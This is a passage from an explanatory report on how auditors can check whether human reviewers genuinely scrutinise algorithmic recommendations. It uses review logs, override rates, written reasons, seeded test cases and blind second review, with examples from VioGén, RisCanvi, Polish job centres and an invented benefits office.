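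If the officers are right, the time suited the task they had been given, since a few seconds of a voice recording are usually enough to tell whether the speaker is a man. Ten minutes on the same check would not have saved a civilian man whom the system had marked by mistake. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests that automation bias, pressure to produce targets and fatigue probably explain such hurried reviews. The officers' testimony adds a simpler reason, that the army did not require them to look at the underlying intelligence. An auditor should ask for the reviewers' instructions before judging their times, because when a whole team is fast, the instructions are a more likely cause than individual carelessness.

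### Innocent reasons for a short time

If a file was open only briefly, the reviewer cannot have read all of it in that session. The reviewer may still have had good grounds for the decision, but an auditor can tell such cases from rubber-stamping only if the log has the right fields.

| Explanation | Example | What the log needs |
|---|---|---|
| Easy case | The claimant has written to say that she has started a full-time job and no longer needs the benefit | Page times, and a reason that cites her letter |
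| Earlier session | The reviewer read the file on Monday and decided on Tuesday | Every opening and closing of the case, with the file version |
| Reading elsewhere | The reviewer read a printout or telephoned the claimant | Entries for printing, downloads and calls, linked to the case |
| Batch entry | The reviewer studied ten cases in the morning and entered all ten answers at noon | A batch number, and page times for each case before the batch |
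| Shared work | A colleague read the file and wrote a summary | The colleague's account, the time and the summary |

The extra fields help distinguish careful decisions entered in a batch from recommendations approved unread. Both can produce ten answers within a minute at noon, but the log of the careful decisions also contains page times from the morning for each case. The 50 cases in ten seconds that the former Cigna doctor described would have no page times if the doctors never opened the files.

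A case can look easy to a reviewer who stops reading too soon, so a short review may not mean the case was easy. On claim C-1077, a reviewer who stopped at the payslip would have agreed with the model and finished quickly, without reaching the letter on page 11. The auditor can check whether the reviewer opened every document on the office's required list, however short the review was.

Suppose the auditor goes through R-05's 230 fastest cases and finds that earlier sessions, phone calls or a single decisive letter explain 90 of them. For the other 140, R-05 may give an explanation that the office never logged, such as having read the files on paper. The auditor can ask R-05 to describe a few of the cases, and can check the printer's log for the files if it keeps one. Without such evidence, the office can't show that anyone considered these 140 claimants, which is roughly the position Uber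 was in at the Amsterdam court. Most of the decisions will still be right, but if the model's usual error rate holds, about 14 of the 140 recommendations were wrong, and the auditor can't tell from the times which ones.

### Long times and minimum-time rules

A long open time is much weaker evidence, because a window stays open whether or not anyone is looking at it. R-05 was at lunch during some of their 70 reviews that lasted an hour. Brysbaert's reading speeds assume that people stay on task, and he expects slower reading in ordinary conditions, where people get interrupted and their minds wander. A reviewer may also sit in front of the file for 15 minutes and take in very little of it.

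Long review times are evidence of a meaningful review when other log entries are consistent with them. R-03 spent time on four documents, and longer on the six pages of bank statements than on the single-page letter that decided the case. When someone leaves a window open by accident, the log usually shows one page for the whole period.

An auditor can find many false review times with simple arithmetic. If a reviewer has 6,000 minutes a month for this work and the recorded open times add up to 9,000, some files were open in parallel or while the reviewer was away. The auditor can also look for overlapping sessions from one account and count each minute only once.

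A minimum waiting time produces more of these false long reviews. Suppose the office blocks the answer buttons until a file has been open for ten minutes. R-05 can open ten files at 9:00, answer emails, and approve all ten between 9:10 and 9:12. Each record then shows at least ten minutes of review, and the average speed looks normal. The log, however, shows more than 100 minutes of open time within a 12-minute period. If the software counts only the front window, R-05 can still open one file at a time and look at a phone, moving the mouse if the software requires that too.

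A careful reviewer who settles five easy cases a day in two minutes each would also spend 40 of the day's 300 minutes waiting.

The office would do better to let reviewers answer when they are ready and use the three-minute minimum to select cases for a second look. Each week, a supervisor could read a sample of the decisions made in under three minutes and ask the reviewers how they reached them. Reviewers would then gain little by waiting, as long as the supervisor also reads some of the slower decisions.

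## What agreement rates, overrides and written reasons show

The auditor used review times to find 140 cases that R-05 decided suspiciously fast, but review times can't show which of those decisions were wrong. Comparing the reviewers' decisions with the model's recommendations seems a more direct test. Last month, the benefits office's reviewers rejected or changed 80 of the model's 2,000 recommendations, an override rate of 4% and an agreement rate of 96%. Managers like these figures because they can get them quickly from a database.

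### What 80 overrides can mean

The model was wrong in 200 of the 2,000 cases. The same 80 overrides could come from very different reviewing.

| Which recommendations the reviewers overrode | Wrong ones caught | Detection rate | Claimants who wrongly lose their payment | Right ones rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only wrong ones | 80 | 40% | 120 | 0 |
| A random 4% | 8 | 4% | 192 | 72 |
| Only right ones | 0 | 0% | 200 | 80 |

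The case in the last row is unlikely but possible. For example, reviewers might reject recommendations when a claimant's letter is moving but has no bearing on entitlement.

The detection rate is the number of correct overrides divided by the number of wrong recommendations. If reviewers make 80 overrides, three quarters of them correct, and 200 recommendations are wrong, they catch 60 of the 200 errors, or 30%. The log shows only how many overrides there were. To learn how many were correct and how many recommendations were wrong, somebody has to find out what the right answers were.

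An auditor who knows the model's error rate can use the override rate to calculate the minimum number of mistakes reviewers made. If the model was wrong in 200 cases and reviewers overrode 80 recommendations, they let at least 120 errors through. If the model was wrong in only 40 cases, at least 40 of those 80 overrides were mistakes. A 4% override rate can therefore be too low in one office and too high in another.

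The agreement rate also doesn't measure the model's accuracy. A supplier who advertised the 96% agreement rate as accuracy would overstate this model's accuracy by six percentage points. If the reviewers approved everything, the agreement rate would be 100% however accurate the model was.

An auditor should also ask what the office counts as an override. A reviewer who moves the date a payment stops from 1 July to 2 July has changed the recommendation, but the claimant still loses the payment. The office should separately count changes that alter the result.

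### What to set beside the rate

The office can estimate the missing numbers by having an experienced colleague reread some files without seeing the model's recommendation or the reviewer's answer. Suppose the colleague rereads all 80 overridden cases and a random 192 of the 1,920 upheld ones, and finds that 60 overrides were right and 14 of the 192 upheld recommendations were wrong. That suggests about 140 errors among all the upheld cases. Reviewers would then have caught 60 of about 200 errors, a detection rate of 30%. Because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be between about 21% and 42%. At 15 minutes a file, the rereading takes 68 hours, so the office might do it once a quarter.

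An office that saves time by rereading only the overrides will learn whether its reviewers intervene correctly, but nothing about what they missed.

Appeals add evidence from people with a strong motive to find errors. When a claimant wins an appeal against an approved stop, the auditor can look up which version of the file the reviewer had and whether it already contained the decisive document. But few people appeal. If 5% did, as Cigna estimated for its patients, 140 claimants whose payments were wrongly stopped would file about seven appeals. People whose payments continue by mistake have no reason to appeal, so appeals won't reveal mistaken overrides.

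Comparing reviewers' override counts takes less work than reviewing the case files. Suppose reviewers R-01 to R-05 each handled 400 cases and made 15, 18, 34, 12 and 1 overrides respectively. If the software assigns cases at random and 10% of its recommendations are wrong, each reviewer received about 40 wrong recommendations. Five people with the same habits would nearly always make between 8 and 24 overrides each. Even if R-05's one override was right, R-05 missed about 39 of the 40 errors. R-03's 34 overrides could mean that R-03 catches most errors or simply distrusts the model, and someone has to check the files to tell which. The comparison fails if cases aren't assigned at random, for example if a supervisor gives R-05 all the simple claims.

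To interpret changes over time, the auditor needs to know what else changed. If the override rate falls from 8% to 4% in six months, the reviewers may be tired, or a new version of the model may make fewer mistakes. The version number in each record helps to tell these explanations apart. If rereading the cases shows that errors doubled after an update but the override rate did not change, that is a bad sign, because careful reviewers would have overridden more decisions.

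### Spanish police and the VioGén score

Spanish authorities use VioGén to follow up cases of women who report violence by a partner or former partner. Police fill in a questionnaire, an algorithm returns a risk level, and the level determines how much police protection the woman receives. Officers can raise the level by hand, according to The Markup's *Police are looking to algorithms to predict domestic violence* (2022).

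Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) reports that the algorithm's score is left unchanged 95% of the time. Eticas had no access to the system's data and took the figure from a 2014 publication. The audit also restates the figure as 95% of officers choosing not to change the score, which is a different claim, since a few officers could have made most of the changes. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that officials still gave a rate of about 95% a decade after the 2014 publication. Police practice may have barely changed in those ten years, or the officials may have been repeating an old number.

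The 95% agreement rate does not show whether the officers were right to agree. The Star also reports that 8% of the women whom the algorithm rated at negligible risk, and 14% of those at low risk, reported further harm. A judicial review examined 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed, and 55 of those women had been rated at negligible or low risk. Evidently, a higher level might have helped in some cases. But these figures don't separate the scores that officers accepted from those they changed, so they are weak evidence about the officers' judgement.

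VioGén's scores are forecasts, which makes them harder to check than the benefits office's recommendations. Among women with an 8% risk, about eight in 100 will suffer further harm even if every rating is correct, so a colleague could not identify individual errors by rereading the files. An auditor might instead compare women whose scores officers raised with women who kept the same original score. That comparison is also ambiguous, because a higher risk level brings more protection. If the officers chose well and the protection worked, the two groups could suffer equal harm, and the officers' changes would look unnecessary.

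In their account on the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, the Eticas auditors write that officers raise the risk level in only 5% of cases. They add that others have suggested officers do so less often when they feel overworked. Women are in no less danger when the police are busy, so a real drop would be good evidence that some officers accept scores because they lack time. Confirming the drop would require a count of changes by station and week. The auditors also warn that without clear instructions on when to intervene, a woman's score may depend on which officer files her case.

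### Catalan prisons and RisCanvi

Prisons in Catalonia use a program called RisCanvi to estimate, among other things, the risk that an inmate will reoffend. Staff rate each inmate on a set of factors, 43 in the full version, usually every six months. The program combines the ratings into a low, medium or high risk, which informs decisions about parole and temporary leave. Pascual (2021) reports in *RisCanvi* that staff can change the result if they think it is wrong. Jordi Camps, who heads the prison service's rehabilitation work, told him that they do so in only 1% of cases.

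Camps gave a second figure in AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*. About 100 staff validators check the program's result against the information that colleagues entered, and Camps said their decision matches the result "in 95% of cases, if not more". The two figures are compatible but may describe different steps. Neither comes with the period it covers or the number of cases, and an auditor could not use either without that number.

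Camps also said that human review lets the service correct cultural or ethnic bias in the predictions, according to Planas Bou's *Catalunya usa un algoritmo para ayudar a decidir a qué presos concede* (2021). At a 1% rate of changes, review can correct bias in at most one assessment in 100, which might be enough if the bias is small. Dribia Data Research's audit of the algorithm, *Informe Tiresias* (2024), found no serious discrimination by sex, age or nationality in the full version, but the short screening version made more errors for foreigners when predicting reoffending.

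The audit also measured how often the program is wrong. The full version did not give a high rating to 72% of the inmates who later reoffended violently, and it gave one to about 10% of those who didn't. If about five inmates in 100 reoffend violently, which is the audit's rough figure, the program misclassifies about 13 in 100. Staff who change one result in 100 could correct at most one of those 13. This count is harsh, because the audit treats a medium rating as a miss and nobody can know in advance who will reoffend. Even so, a 99% agreement rate doesn't imply that the program is 99% accurate.

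Staff may have good reasons to agree with RisCanvi. Carlos Castillo, a computer scientist in Barcelona who has studied the program, told Pascual that people given the same 43 items perform about as well as it does. Staff supply the ratings, so the result already reflects their view of the inmate. Camps also wanted consistency, since staff have biases. He said rapists, for example, often behave very well in prison, which may mislead an official who judges by conduct.

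But two judges who are each right only moderately often should disagree in more than 1 in 100 cases. Castillo Ocaranza adds in his account of the research that the program tends to be more lenient than the experts, so experts applying their stricter view would presumably raise more than 1% of its results. This suggests some deference, although experts may judge differently in a study than in a prison. Staff may also find it hard to argue with a result they don't understand. Euronews (2024) reports that frontline staff interviewed for an audit were confused about how the program's final risk level is determined.

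An agreement rate also covers only completed assessments, so it leaves out everyone who has no score. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents had* (2025) reports that 7,302 inmates were involved in violent incidents in Catalan prisons between 2017 and 2022. Of these, 5,785 had no valid assessment at the time, because nobody had made one or it had expired.

### Polish job centres, where clerks agreed without believing

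From 2014 to 2019, every public employment office in Poland had to use a computer tool to sort unemployed people into three profiles (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, 2020). The tool put 2% in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third, according to HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research. People in the third profile lost access to most job programmes and could not appeal (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, 2018).

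The clerks had plenty to correct. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) concluded in *Are the algorithms misleading?* that the tool failed basic methodological standards, because its data on the unemployed were unreliable and its designers had fitted the formula to their prior assumptions.

Yet in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, a study based on interviews, documents and statistics, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) found that clerks who were critical of the tool were reluctant to overrule it. The researchers attribute this to the policy and to how the offices were run, not simply to trust in computers. HIIG adds that the rules made it difficult to change a person's category. So an auditor can't take a low override rate as a sign that staff believe in the system.

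The study also found that clerks worked around the tool without openly correcting it, and override counts don't include these workarounds. A clerk might, for instance, enter a more favourable answer so that the program returns a different profile, and the record would then show that the clerk agreed with the program. The benefits office would have the same problem if reviewers could correct a field and run the model again, so its log should keep the inputs and recommendation from every run, not just the last.

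Martínez Cristóbal (2026), in *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano*, uses VioGén and RisCanvi to suggest why officials agree with the program. An official who contradicts it has to justify this to superiors in writing, and takes all the blame if a released prisoner reoffends. An official who follows it can treat the same outcome as a statistical error. He bases this argument on existing audits, not on new counts of officials' decisions. An auditor can test it by counting how often officials raise and lower risk scores, because those who fear blame should raise them much more often. This takes little work, but neither the 95% nor the 1% is broken down by direction.

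### A reason that fits only one case

Unlike a click, a written reason can show which fact the reviewer relied on, but only if the reason is specific. The examples below all come from the invented office.

| Reason | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|
| "Agree with recommendation" | Nothing, since it repeats the click |
| "Evidence reviewed, criteria met" | Nothing, since it would fit any of the 2,000 files |
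| "Payslip of 3 May, p. 4: earnings above limit" | Whether page 4 shows this, though the words are the model's own |
| "Letter, p. 11: extra pay in May was a one-off" | Whether page 11 supports this and was on the screen before the reviewer answered |
| "April and May payslips above limit; letter, p. 11, confirms the longer hours are permanent" | All three documents, and that the reviewer considered an innocent explanation before approving |

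The last example matters because most reasons will accompany approvals, and reasons for approving can be as specific as reasons for rejecting. Reasons are particularly convincing when they include facts the model did not have. The ICO's 2019 advice on human review, summarised by Data Protection Report, gives the example of a recruiter who interviews a candidate after the software has counted years of experience. A reason based on that interview can't have come from the software's output.

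To test whether a written reason is specific, an auditor can give a colleague the reason and five files and ask which file it belongs to. The auditor can then open the cited page and check the page times to see whether the reviewer viewed it. If a reviewer cites page 11 but never had it on the screen, the reason came from somewhere else, perhaps a colleague who read the file or the text of an earlier case.

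Even a true and specific reason may not be why the reviewer made the decision, since people can decide first and look for support afterwards. A reason the reviewer saved before seeing the recommendation is better evidence, because they could not have written it to justify agreeing.

### Copied reasons

To find copied text, the auditor can convert the reasons to lower case, remove punctuation and numbers, and count how often each reason occurs. The auditor removes the numbers because "Payslip of 3 May, p. 4" and "Payslip of 7 May, p. 2" may come from one template. If 310 of R-05's 400 reasons are "Evidence reviewed, criteria met", no further analysis is necessary.

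Exact matching misses reasons that have been slightly edited, so the second step compares short runs of words. For example, "payslip shows earnings above the limit" contains four runs of three words, and "payslip clearly shows earnings above the limit" contains five. They share three of six different runs, so their similarity is 3/6, or 0.5. Unrelated reasons would score close to zero. A program can compare all of a reviewer's reasons in seconds, both with each other and with the text of the model's recommendations. A close match with the model's text may mean the reviewer pasted its explanation into the form.

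Repeated wording does not by itself show misconduct. If the office receives 60 claims from workers at one factory whose pay rose in the same month, a careful reviewer will write nearly the same sentence 60 times. The auditor should therefore ignore the shared wording and check the details specific to each claim against its file. If a reason cites a payslip on page 4, but page 4 of that file is a tenancy agreement, that is much stronger evidence of copying than a high similarity score.

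Timestamps also help auditors check written reasons. Someone who types 40 words a minute needs a minute and a half to write a 60-word reason. If the record shows that the reviewer saved the text four seconds after opening the form, the reviewer pasted it, and the auditor can ask where it came from.

### Reasons that an assistant drafted

Most of these checks fail if the reviewer uses an AI assistant to write the reasons. Suppose R-05 has a tool that reads the file and drafts a reason for whichever answer R-05 has selected. Each draft will name the right page, quote the right amount and differ from the one before, so a colleague will easily match it to its file and the similarity scores will be low. This is evidence that the assistant processed the file, but not that R-05 did. Manji's engineer also had review agents draft the reviews, but disclosed this when asked.

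The auditor can test such a reason by asking the same assistant to justify the opposite answer for the same file. If it produces an equally specific reason for keeping the payment, the original reason doesn't explain why R-05 chose to stop it.

A reviewer who writes slowly, or in a second language, can reasonably jot down "p. 11, one-off" and let the assistant turn it into a sentence the claimant can understand. The office can allow this if the log keeps the reviewer's own words, the draft and the final text, and labels the draft as the assistant's. The form should also ask for the reviewer's note before the assistant becomes available.

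Agreement rates, overrides and written reasons do not reveal whether a reviewer is using an AI assistant on a private phone. A sudden change in the length or style of a reviewer's reasons justifies asking about it but is not proof. Software that claims to recognise AI-written text misses some of it and wrongly flags some human writing, and a reason of one or two sentences gives it little text to analyse. A short conversation soon after the decision is more reliable. The supervisor can pick two of the previous day's cases and ask the reviewer what decided them and what would have changed the answer.

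### When a rate becomes a target

An override rate that matches the model's error rate does not show that reviewers are catching its errors. Suppose a manager learns that 10% of a model's recommendations to stop payments are wrong, and so requires reviewers to override 10% of them. One team overrides 130 of 2,000 recommendations and is right in 120 of those cases. It catches 60% of the errors but misses the target, because its override rate is only 6.5%. A second team overrides 200 cases chosen at random. It meets the target but catches only about 20 errors, and lets about 180 people keep payments they are not entitled to.

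Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure loses its value once people have a reason to steer it. If managers instead treat each override as a fault in the process, reviewers will make fewer, and the falling rate will look like proof that the model has improved.

An override rate is useful only if someone acts on it, and without some threshold R-05 will carry on as before. But crossing the threshold can trigger a reading of cases instead of a judgement about the reviewer. The benefits office might read 20 of a reviewer's files, half of them approvals, whenever the number of overrides falls outside 8 to 24. R-03 and R-05 would both qualify this month, though R-03 may turn out to be the best reviewer in the office. The supervisor should also read a few files from the other three, because otherwise a reviewer could avoid attention by overriding about 16 cases a month,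 whatever was in them.

The ICO's 2019 advice follows the same order. Monitoring reports flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system, and the finding against them depends on whether they can show that they genuinely assessed its outputs. The ICO also wants training to teach reviewers roughly how often the system could be wrong. In the benefits office, R-05 would then know that about 40 of 400 recommendations are wrong, and could see that a single override is too few before a supervisor raised it.

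Whoever reviews the files needs a standard to judge them by. Gemma Galdón, who heads Eticas, told Pascual that an organisation must give staff very clear instructions about when they may depart from an algorithm, because otherwise some will always trust the software and validate its result. In the same article, Lorena Jaume-Palasí, an expert on the ethics of algorithms, described the opposite failure, in which people reject recommendations that don't fit their prejudices. The supervisor should therefore also break down the overrides by the claimants' nationality, sex and age. If nearly all of R-03's 34 overrides favoured claimants with local surnames, the high rate would be a concern even if all 34 decisions were correct, because R-03 may have approved equally wrong recommendations against everyone else.

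## Testing reviewers with cases whose right answer is known

The benefits office can give its reviewers cases whose answer it already knows, instead of working out the right answers afterwards. These seeded cases look like all the others in the reviewer's queue. Some carry a wrong recommendation, and others, the controls, carry a right one. Without controls, a reviewer who rejected every recommendation would get a perfect score.

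### Building the cases and keeping them harmless

The best test cases come from old files whose correct outcome the office has since established, for example because the claimant won an appeal. Two experienced colleagues read each file without seeing the recommendation, and the office uses the file only if both reach the established answer. For a seeded error, the office should reuse the model's own mistaken recommendation where it can, because an invented mistake may be cruder than a real one.

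The office then has to disguise the files. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, inserted 100 mammograms with known results, half of them showing cancer, into a hospital's routine breast screening. They invented names, dates of birth and record numbers but kept each patient's true year of birth. None of the 14 radiologists reported recognising a test case. A benefits file is harder to disguise because it contains many dates, which the office would have to move forward together. The office would also need to replace addresses and employers, and have someone ready to answer if a reviewer telephones the "claimant".

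Suppose the office prepares 40 seeded errors and 40 controls and spreads them over a month at random times. Each reviewer gets eight of each, or fewer than one test case a day among 20 real ones.

A test case must never stop a payment or send a letter. The office can keep the list of test claims in the executor, the program that carries out approved actions, where the reviewer's screen can't access it. When a reviewer answers a test claim, the executor writes the record, marks it as a test and sends nothing to the payment system. As a second safeguard, the test claim numbers should not exist in the payment system. The office also has to exclude test cases from its monthly override rate and any data it uses to retrain the model.

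Software can score the answers, but a person should read the reasons too. If the planted error was a misread payslip and a reviewer keeps the payment because the tenancy agreement is missing, the software counts the error as caught although the reviewer missed it. The office also needs to decide beforehand how to score "not enough information". Afterwards, each reviewer should see their results with the page that settled each case.

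### Fake weapons in real luggage

Airports have for years tested baggage screeners with threats they know to be fake. Threat image projection adds a picture of a gun or an explosive to the X-ray image of a real traveller's bag, and when the screener spots it, the system immediately reveals that it was fake. Many countries require the method, and screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must take remedial training (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*). The EDPS (2025), the EU institutions' privacy watchdog, recommends the method as a model for keeping people alert when they oversee automated decisions.

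Becker and colleagues tested whether inserting cases with known answers also improves the search for real targets. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for the letter T among Ls, and 10% of the 250 ordinary displays contained one. When the researchers added 50 displays with a known target and told the students the answer after each, the students found more of the targets in the ordinary displays. Later experiments suggested that the students improved because they expected targets more often, not because of the feedback alone. The improvement was also mostly limited to targets that resembled the inserted ones.

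The same test cases can train reviewers or measure them, but it's hard to do both at once. To measure how reviewers normally work, the office should insert few cases and hold back the results until the end of the month. To sharpen their attention, it should insert more and reveal the answer immediately, but expect the scores to overstate how well they normally do. Either way, test cases built around misread payslips will probably do little to measure or improve how well reviewers catch other kinds of error.

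### Why people miss rare things

How often errors appear in a test matters more than how many cases it has. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for a tool among overlapping, see-through pictures of objects. When half of the images contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30%, although the pictures were no harder, because they had learned not to expect a tool.

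Searchers also adjust their expectations to each kind of target. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players looking for 78 illegal items in a game found 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Evans and colleagues found the effect among experts doing their real job. The cases they inserted raised the share of cancers in the radiologists' work from about 0.3% to only about 1%, and the radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Nine months later, six of them read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that were missed in the clinic. The researchers concede that the laboratory differed from the clinic in other ways, but argue that the radiologists should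 have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients seemed real.

The benefits office's model is wrong in 10% of cases, whereas guns in bags are much rarer, so the effect should be weaker at the office. The experiments also tested people looking at pictures, which is a different task from weighing documents. Still, an office that tests its reviewers in one afternoon on files of which half are wrong is repeating the laboratory half of the radiologists' study, and would learn how well reviewers do when they expect errors. A particular error, such as a misread foreign payslip, may also occur only twice a year, and reviewers could miss it even if they reliably catch common errors.

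### What 30 catches out of 40 are worth

The reviewers overrode 30 of the 40 seeded errors and, wrongly, four of the 40 controls.

| Cases | Number | Overridden | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors, all reviewers | 40 | 30 | 75% | About 60–86% |
| Controls, all reviewers | 40 | 4 | 10% | About 4–23% |
| Seeded errors, one reviewer | 8 | 6 | 75% | About 41–93% |

The interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. It is narrow enough to be useful to the team, since reviewers who catch at least 60% of such errors are clearly not approving everything.

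With eight seeded errors a month, the interval around one reviewer's catch rate is too wide to support any judgement of that person. A reviewer who catches only half of the errors would still get six or more out of eight about one time in seven. A reviewer who catches 90% would get six or fewer nearly one time in five. Narrowing the interval to about ten points either side would take about 72 seeded errors, or nine months of testing, and by then the reviewer's catch rate may have changed. The office can still discuss missed cases with a reviewer to understand what happened, but shouldn't rank reviewers by score.

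### Telling right from wrong, and how much doubt it takes

The two rates have to be read together, because a team that overrides more readily will catch more errors and also reject more good recommendations, even if it is no better at telling good recommendations from bad ones. Signal detection theory gives separate measures of that ability and of the team's readiness to override.

Imagine that every file leaves the reviewer with some amount of doubt about the recommendation. Wrong recommendations cause more doubt on average, but the amounts vary and the two groups overlap. The reviewer overrides when the doubt passes a certain cut-off. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the averages of the two groups, measured in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread. If the amounts of doubt follow bell curves of equal width, the two override rates are enough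 to calculate it:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(wrong-override rate)

Here z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve. In the office's test, z(0.75) is 0.674 and z(0.10) is −1.282, so d′ is about 1.96. A reviewer who can't tell wrong recommendations from right ones has a d′ of zero. A reviewer with a d′ of 1.96 would pick out the wrong recommendation about 92% of the time when shown one wrong and one right side by side. With only 80 test cases, the true d′ could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.3 to 2.6.

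The reviewers overrode 10% of the controls, which puts their cut-off for overriding at about 1.28 standard deviations above their average doubt about a right recommendation.

### The test against the log

If the reviewers treated real cases as they treated the test cases, they would override 75% of the 200 wrong recommendations each month and 10% of the 1,800 right ones, or about 330 in total (150 + 180). The log shows 80 overrides, which is the 4% rate that managers liked.

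Small samples don't easily explain the gap, because even the lowest rates in the two intervals predict about 190 overrides. The test results could match the log if the wrong-override rate were near 4% and the model almost never made errors, but the colleague who reread a sample of last month's files found evidence of about 200 errors.

That rereading also allows us to calculate sensitivity on the real cases. It put the detection rate at 30%, and the 20 mistaken overrides are about 1.1% of the right recommendations. These rates give a d′ of about 1.76, close to the test result, but the cut-off is about 2.29, up from 1.28 in the test. This suggests that reviewers can tell right recommendations from wrong ones about as well in their daily work as in the test, but need far more doubt before they override one.

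*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when threats become rarer, people become less willing to report one, so they miss a larger share of threats and raise fewer false alarms. They also decide faster that a bag is clear. Research on rare targets often finds the same pattern.

The two rates don't rule out another explanation, that the reviewers approve 60% of real cases unread and treat the other 40% as they treated the test. They would then catch 60 errors, as the log suggests. They would also make 72 wrong overrides at the test's rate of 10%, but only about 29 if the true rate is 4%, which isn't far from the 20 in the log. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most missed rare targets to a milder kind of inattention, after an experiment with 60 people. Reviewers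 who hesitate to override need clearer standards and protection from blame, while reviewers who don't read need a smaller caseload or closer supervision. The review times can help the office decide between the explanations, since R-05's 230 very fast cases fit the second.

The reviewers did better on the test either because they recognised some of the test cases or because those cases differed from the real ones. The office can check the first explanation by comparing the recorded time spent on each case. If reviewers spent 14 minutes on the typical test case and four on the typical real case of the same length, they probably noticed which cases were tests.

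An office can easily build a misleading test by accident. Errors found on appeal are probably easier to spot than other errors, so a test made from them will overstate the detection rate. If the office uses correct recommendations that resemble its seeded errors as controls, reviewers will find them harder to judge than ordinary correct recommendations and will wrongly override more of them.

If the 80 overrides come from the month before the test and the staff knew a test was coming, they may have read everything more carefully while it ran. The office should therefore compare the test with real cases from the same month, and also look at the month after.

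Until the office settles the question, it should treat 75% as what its reviewers can do under test conditions, and the 30% from rereading as the better estimate of what claimants get.

### Blind second review

For many real cases, nobody can establish the right answer in advance. Instead, a second reviewer can decide the same case without knowing the first one's answer. The EDPS distinguishes this parallel version of the four-eyes principle from a sequential version, in which the second person confirms or challenges the first. The sequential version allows more reflection, but the first answer can sway the second person. The model's recommendation can do the same, so the second reviewer at the benefits office should not see it either. Two reviewers who both deferred to the model would agree even when it was wrong.

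Suppose the office draws 100 real cases at random each month and holds them until both reviewers have answered. The first reviewers stop 96 payments and the second reviewers stop 88. They agree in 90 cases, but two people who decided at random and stopped payments at those rates would agree in about 85. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible beyond chance. Here it is about 0.34, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

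A third person then settles the ten disagreements. If they find that the first reviewer wrongly stopped the payment in seven of them, seven claimants keep their money because the office held their cases. The result also suggests that reviewers miss about 140 errors a month, though a sample of 100 leaves a wide margin of error. The whole check takes about 28 hours, compared with 20 for the seeded cases.

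Every case in the sample is real, so it avoids the problem of unrealistic test cases. But agreement between reviewers doesn't prove that their answer is right. If both learned the same mistaken rule about overtime, they will make the same mistake, and comparing their answers won't reveal it. Seeded cases can expose such an error if whoever wrote the answers doesn't share it.

Seeding known cases doesn't replace a second reader either. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known targets did not improve sensitivity compared with having two people screen each image. The EDPS's 2026 checklist, discussed below, calls for more than one person to independently oversee every decision with legal effects. That would take the benefits office another 500 hours a month, so it can either double its staff or limit second review to a sample and the decisions that do the most harm.

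### Staff, workload and disputed answers

The office can answer the objection that seeding deceives staff by telling reviewers and their representatives that it runs tests, how often, and what it does with the results. It would keep secret only which cases are tests, much as exam questions are kept secret until the exam. The radiologists in the hospital study all gave written consent beforehand, and the researchers told them that a case was inserted if they tried to file an abnormal report on it.

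How the office uses the results matters more than whether the tests are secret. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a draft that has since been replaced, proposed testing assessors with misleading data. It also warned that monitoring can make them less inclined to question an algorithm openly. Reviewers who fear a bad score on the controls have a reason to approve doubtful recommendations, while those who fear missing a seeded error have a reason to reject them. The office avoids both problems by using the scores to fix the caseload, the screen and the training, and by reporting them for the team as a whole.

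At 15 minutes each, 80 test cases take 20 hours, a modest 4% of the reviewers' time, and the blind second reviews add to that. Since the office has no spare hours, it has to lower the monthly cap on real cases, here from 2,000 to 1,920. Otherwise the added work will make reviewers rush, which the test is meant to detect.

Reviewers may override a control because they have seen something that the two colleagues missed, so the office should reread all four overridden controls before it publishes a result. If one reviewer turns out to be right, that case counts as a caught error, and the score changes to 31 of 41 errors caught and three of 39 controls overridden. If experienced people still disagree after rereading, the case has no known answer and doesn't belong in the test. The test therefore leaves out the hardest judgements, such as whether a claimant's explanation is credible, and a good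 score is little evidence of how reviewers handle those. Blind second review at least shows how often they disagree about them.

### Treating the review as something to validate

Several recent proposals would make such tests routine. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, lists regular "red team" anomaly injections (planted errors), with reviewers' accuracy and speed recorded each time. It limits these injections to situations where they don't harm reviewers' performance or affect individuals. It also lists the error detection rate as a performance indicator, records of how often reviewers disagree with each other, and periodic tests of how they decide without the system. When the system changes, the organisation should re-evaluate its oversight, because the change can make earlier training obsolete.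 The EDPS describes the checklist as an aid to reflection, not a formal compliance test, so an office can't use a completed checklist as proof that it meets the law.

Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), in *VITAL*, propose a framework for validating AI agents in drug development. They warn that a plausible final output can hide an ineffective human review. The framework therefore assesses the risk of a use before counting any safeguards, and treats human review as a control that the organisation has to validate as part of the workflow.

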